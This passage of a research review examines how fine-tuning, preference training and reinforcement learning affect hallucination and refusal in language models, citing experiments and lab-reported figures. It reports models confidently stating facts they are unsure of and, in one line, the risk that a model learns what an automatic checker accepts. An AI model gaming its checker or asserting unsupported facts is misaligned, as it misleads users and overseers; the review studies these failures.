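Prereq-Tune, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, doesn't remove unfamiliar facts. It teaches them to the model first, so that no training answer asks for something the model lacks:

1. Train a small set of added parameters (a LoRA) on the facts that the training answers will need.
2. Freeze it, add a second LoRA and train that one on the task, such as writing biographies.
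3. Remove the first LoRA and keep the second.

The second LoRA should learn how to write a biography from stored knowledge without learning the facts. To make it rely more on that knowledge, the team used invented people and trained several versions of the first LoRA, each holding different facts about the same person. The correct biography then depends on which version is used, so the model can't do well by guessing.

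Prereq-Tune reached 45.3% precision on biographies of real people, compared with 32.7% for ordinary tuning on real data. It made an average of 16.0 claims per biography rather than 20.8. About 7 claims were true with either method, but false claims fell from about 14 to 9. Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the training answers, and Prereq-Tune was more precise at every number of claims. When they trained on the same invented biographies without the first step, precision was only 15.4%.

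Short questions test recall better, since a model can't gain by leaving out details. On PopQA, Prereq-Tune raised accuracy from 46.4% to 47.9%. Training only on facts the model knows, as Ghosal and colleagues recommend, raised biography precision to 41.2%, but PopQA accuracy was 45.3%, slightly below ordinary tuning. In this comparison, the methods did much more to stop models adding false details than to help them recall facts.

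The team also extended the method by adding questions about invented facts that they had deliberately not taught the model, with "I don't know" as the training answer. The model correctly answered 54.9% of the questions whose answers it knew, compared with 53.2% under ordinary relabelling of unknown examples. It still wrongly declined a third of those questions.

### Lowering confidence in risky facts

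A gentler option is to keep all the answers but train the model to be less certain of some of them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, score each sentence of a training answer for the risk that its facts lack support. For a token in a factual passage, the loss becomes, apart from how they average it over tokens,

$$\ell=-\ln p-\lambda r\ln(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the token, *r* is the risk score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, the loss is lowest when *p* is 1. With it, the lowest point is 1/(1 + λ*r*). At the team's preferred λ of 0.1, a token with a risk of 0.5 is best predicted with about 95% confidence.

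A safeguard switches the penalty off if scaling the token's probability down by the risk score would leave another token more likely than that one. At the maximum risk score of 1, the scaled probability is zero, so the riskiest sentences get no penalty.

Average scores on three factual tests rose only slightly, by 0.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.8 for Qwen3-8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. These tests give the model source passages or check its answer against a supplied text, so they are weak evidence of recall from the model's own parameters. The same limit applies to Xu and colleagues' test of NOVA, in which NOVA did worse than ordinary tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues had also replaced the part of NOVA that judges quality.

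### What developers do in practice

Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta took up this idea for Llama 3 in 2024, aligning the instruction-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pre-training. Alibaba has not released the training mixture for Qwen 3 Instruct, its own tuned version of the model that Becker and colleagues used, so outsiders can't check whether Alibaba does something similar.

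Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Recall Rewrite's calls to GPT-5-mini cost $44 for 3,468 examples, so a million similar examples would cost roughly $13,000. Questioning the base model takes additional computing. A developer would have to repeat the work for every new base model, because each one knows different facts. Becker and colleagues expect more trouble with answers that combine many facts and reasoning steps, for which good test questions are harder to write.

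Qwen 3 Instruct refused to describe 243 of the 500 people, almost as many as Recall Rewrite's model, but it made 6,100 true claims compared with 2,561. A cautious model can evidently still give detailed answers about the people it does describe. Alibaba used far more data and additional stages of training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the data or the extra stages made the difference.

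## Whether preference training and reinforcement learning repair the damage

Instruction tuning trains a model to give answers that someone else wrote, whether or not the model knows the facts in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a score called a reward, and updates make the higher-scoring answers more probable. If "I don't know" scores better than a wrong answer, the model can learn to decline questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone having to work out beforehand which facts it has stored.

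Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A widely used method, direct preference optimisation, minimises the loss

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model made before this training, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as probability shifts from the rejected answer to the chosen one. The pairs can come from any source, so preference training doesn't always use the model's own answers.

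### When refusing costs less than an error

Kang and colleagues tested whether the reward determines how a model handles unfamiliar questions. They trained Llama 2 7B with reinforcement learning on MMLU, adding a fifth option for declining to answer, and on TriviaQA, where the model could reply "I don't know". A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Refusing lost 3 points under one reward scheme and none under the other.

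If a model knows nothing about a four-option question, a random guess earns an average of

$$\tfrac14\times 2-\tfrac34\times 3=-1.75$$

Guessing is therefore better than a refusal penalized by 3 points and worse than an unpenalized one. As expected, when questions became less familiar, the model trained with penalized refusals increasingly guessed at random, while the model trained with unpenalized refusals increasingly declined to answer. Both models still favoured the correct answer on familiar questions.

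The scheme that does not penalize refusals works like a test on which a model should answer only if it is more than 60% confident. Reinforcement learning does not by itself discourage guessing, and a badly chosen reward can teach a model to guess, just as imitation can.

### Reward models guess too

Checking a short answer against a reference is easy, but checking every claim in a long answer is slow and expensive. Developers therefore often train a language model, called a reward model, to predict the score an answer should get, but this model also has gaps in its knowledge.

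Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. Half of the answers to familiar questions were correct in every training set. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, the reward model learned to approve answers to other unfamiliar questions, whether those answers were right or wrong. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were wrong, it learned to reject answers to other unfamiliar questions.

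Kang and colleagues argue that wrongly approving a claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because it rewards the main model for inventing more, so they built what they call a conservative reward model. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, and scored these with FActScore, giving 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. They then trained the reward model, also based on Llama 2 7B, on the scored texts. Where Llama lacks knowledge, most of its claims are false, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar material low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers, which contain true facts that Llama can't recognise as true.

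| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative reward model made far fewer false claims than the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. It described *Sam and Friends* as a series of short films featuring puppets, which gets the format wrong but no longer includes the small yellow dog.

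Some of the advantage may instead come from which model wrote the training text. The conservative reward model was trained on text written by Llama, which resembles the text it later scored, while the standard one was trained on text written by another model.

### OLMo 3 from stage to stage

The developers of OLMo 3 released a copy of the model from the end of each stage of training. Becker and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu entities. The numbers of false claims below are calculated from the published precision and numbers of supported claims.

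| Latest stage | Refusals, biographies | True claims, biographies | False claims, biographies | Precision, biographies | Refusals, WildHalu | Precision, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 30.7% | 7 | 77.9% |
| Preference training | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 45.7% | 25 | 76.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 51.8% | 29 | 78.5% |

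The later training stages more than halved the number of false claims in the biographies without reducing the number of true ones. This is a better result than that of Recall Rewrite, which roughly halved the number of true claims in Becker's main experiment. After the later stages, OLMo refused to write about many more people but wrote more about the rest.

Refusals probably account for most of the rise in precision. With refusals excluded, the average share of true claims per biography rose from about 33% to 49%. If 22% of the first version's claims were true for the people the final version declined to write about, as in the Qwen comparison, skipping those people would alone have raised the first version's average to about 43%. On WildHalu, where the final version refused only 29 entities, precision hardly changed.

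Short questions give no clear sign of better recall either. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, accuracy on PopQA rose from 16.5% to 20.7% with preference training and fell to 14.1% with reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 23.7% to 28.5% and then fell to 25.0%. The drop after reinforcement learning could come from more refusals rather than lost facts.

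The comparison can't show which method helped, because the training data changed along with the method. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.2 million prompts, preference training about 260,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. In many pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. If the larger Qwen model declined to describe obscure people and the smaller one made up their lives, OLMo may have learned to refuse by copying the larger one. This is speculation, but it would explain the jump from 9 refusals to 200. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone would show how much pairing them with rejected answers adds.

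Becker and colleagues also did not test whether matching the tuning answers to the model's knowledge still helps when these later stages follow. On WildHalu, OLMo tuned with Recall Rewrite alone reached 82.7% precision, higher than any released version, but made somewhat fewer true claims than the final release.

### Rewarding true claims directly

OLMo's developers were aiming for a generally useful model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward specifically for long factual answers. They began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through instruction tuning, and trained it to reason before answering. The reward for a properly formatted answer is

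$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\ln(1+F)+\mu B$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that a checker finds support for using web search. *B* is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original Llama, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how a separate judge compared each model's answers with the original model's.

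| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

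The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least useful answers, because the model added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early trial, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

The team's preferred version rewards precision and relevance. It halved the number of unsupported claims and increased supported ones by 23%. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer. Because supported claims also increased, the improvement reflects more than added caution.

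Preference training on pairs of the model's own answers, chosen because they differed in precision, reached almost the same average precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute their better result to both a broader reward and training on newly generated answers.

Chen's reward differs from Kang's in how it treats subjects the model knows little about. An answer with no claims scores 0 for precision, while one with two true claims out of ten scores 2/11, or 0.18. Under Kang's scoring of long answers, the same ten claims would earn 2 × 2 − 8 × 3 = −20 points, so saying nothing would score much better. Chen's reward can train a model to choose its claims more carefully, but it does little to encourage refusing altogether.

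The experiment also doesn't show where the extra true claims come from. The trained model reasons before answering, while the original did not, and reasoning can help a model recall stored facts even without new training. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of such reasoning raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer, so reasoning in the right format was not enough to produce the extra claims. Chen and colleagues used automatic checkers throughout, and acknowledge that a model might learn what a particular checker tends to accept.

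### Mathematical training can reduce refusals

Developers use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. On the same six sets of prompts, Chen and colleagues found lower precision in two reasoning models than in comparable models without this training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suspect that training for logical tasks neglected factual accuracy.

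In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested how such training affects refusals. They trained four models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Like most benchmarks, their scoring gave 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Every prompt nevertheless included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

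The refusal rate on unanswerable questions fell in all four models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it fell from 30% to 8% on a set of unanswerable word problems. In one problem, someone had erased a number from a series of consecutive integers, and the model had to identify it without being told where the series began. The model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on five ordinary mathematics tests fell by between 0 and 7 points. Refusal also carried over to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. The model refused 99% of these, compared with 9% after ordinary mathematical training.

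That last figure is weak evidence about thinly covered facts because, as with UnknownBench, a model can learn to spot flawed questions without recognising gaps in its own knowledge. Song and colleagues also included no answerable factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. The experiment does show that a refusal habit can disappear during training on an unrelated subject, and that a small change in the data and reward can bring it back.

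*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that models became more factual than their non-reasoning starting points when developers first fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the effect of the full sequence as unsettled but describes the loss of refusals as systematic. Models could both become more factual and lose refusals if reasoning helps them recall facts while their reward encourages them to answer even when recall fails.

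### False statements on the way to a right answer

A reward for the final answer alone also has the side effect of strengthening false ideas that the model raised and rejected along the way. If a model considers whether Mount Everest is in Arizona, rejects the idea and then answers the question correctly, the reward strengthens the whole text, including the statement about Arizona.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether six Qwen and OLMo models chose a false statement more often after being rewarded for answers whose reasoning contained it. They trained the models on trivia questions and, separately, on questions about articles and stories. They then took false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and made each one an option in a multiple-choice question. They tested versions of each model saved during training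 on these questions.

The average effect was 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. Retracting a statement made almost no difference. When "None of the above" was available, the models also became 7.23 points less likely to choose it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, similar in form to the one that protected known facts in Kaplan's experiments, reduced the effect by only about half a point, but the penalty's weight was very small.

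The effect was strongest on questions that the models rarely got right. The training method scores each answer relative to other attempts at the same question, so it strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, along with any false statements in its reasoning. Many of these questions probably concern facts that pre-training covered thinly, which would make those facts especially vulnerable.

Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a false statement from a list is not the same as producing it unprompted, although the probability of generating the statements also rose. Their control uses different questions, which leaves some doubt about the cause. A control using false statements from wrong answers to the same questions would better isolate the effect of the reward.

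One remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for the factual accuracy of each step, and reports fewer hallucinations and better mathematical results. But Atmakuru and Goyal point out that penalising every false statement could make models less likely to raise a possibility and then reject it, even though doing so is useful in mathematics.

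### What laboratories report about current models

Developers' own figures suggest that models are improving, though not that they are becoming steadily more cautious. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable's coverage of OpenAI's documentation, gives hallucination rates of 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These models are old, and newer figures can be hard to interpret. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its evaluations.

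According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Its rate of wrong answers on hard factual questions in 12 languages was 12.1%, the lowest among the models compared. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, confidently gave answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. If so, better knowledge would not be the only remedy, since the model could also have expressed its doubt.

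In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Wee and Baghdadi saw a similar trade-off when they trained a small model on answers based on a larger model's knowledge. Anthropic's result does not show which part of training caused the change, but it shows that a newer model can answer more questions without being more reliable overall.
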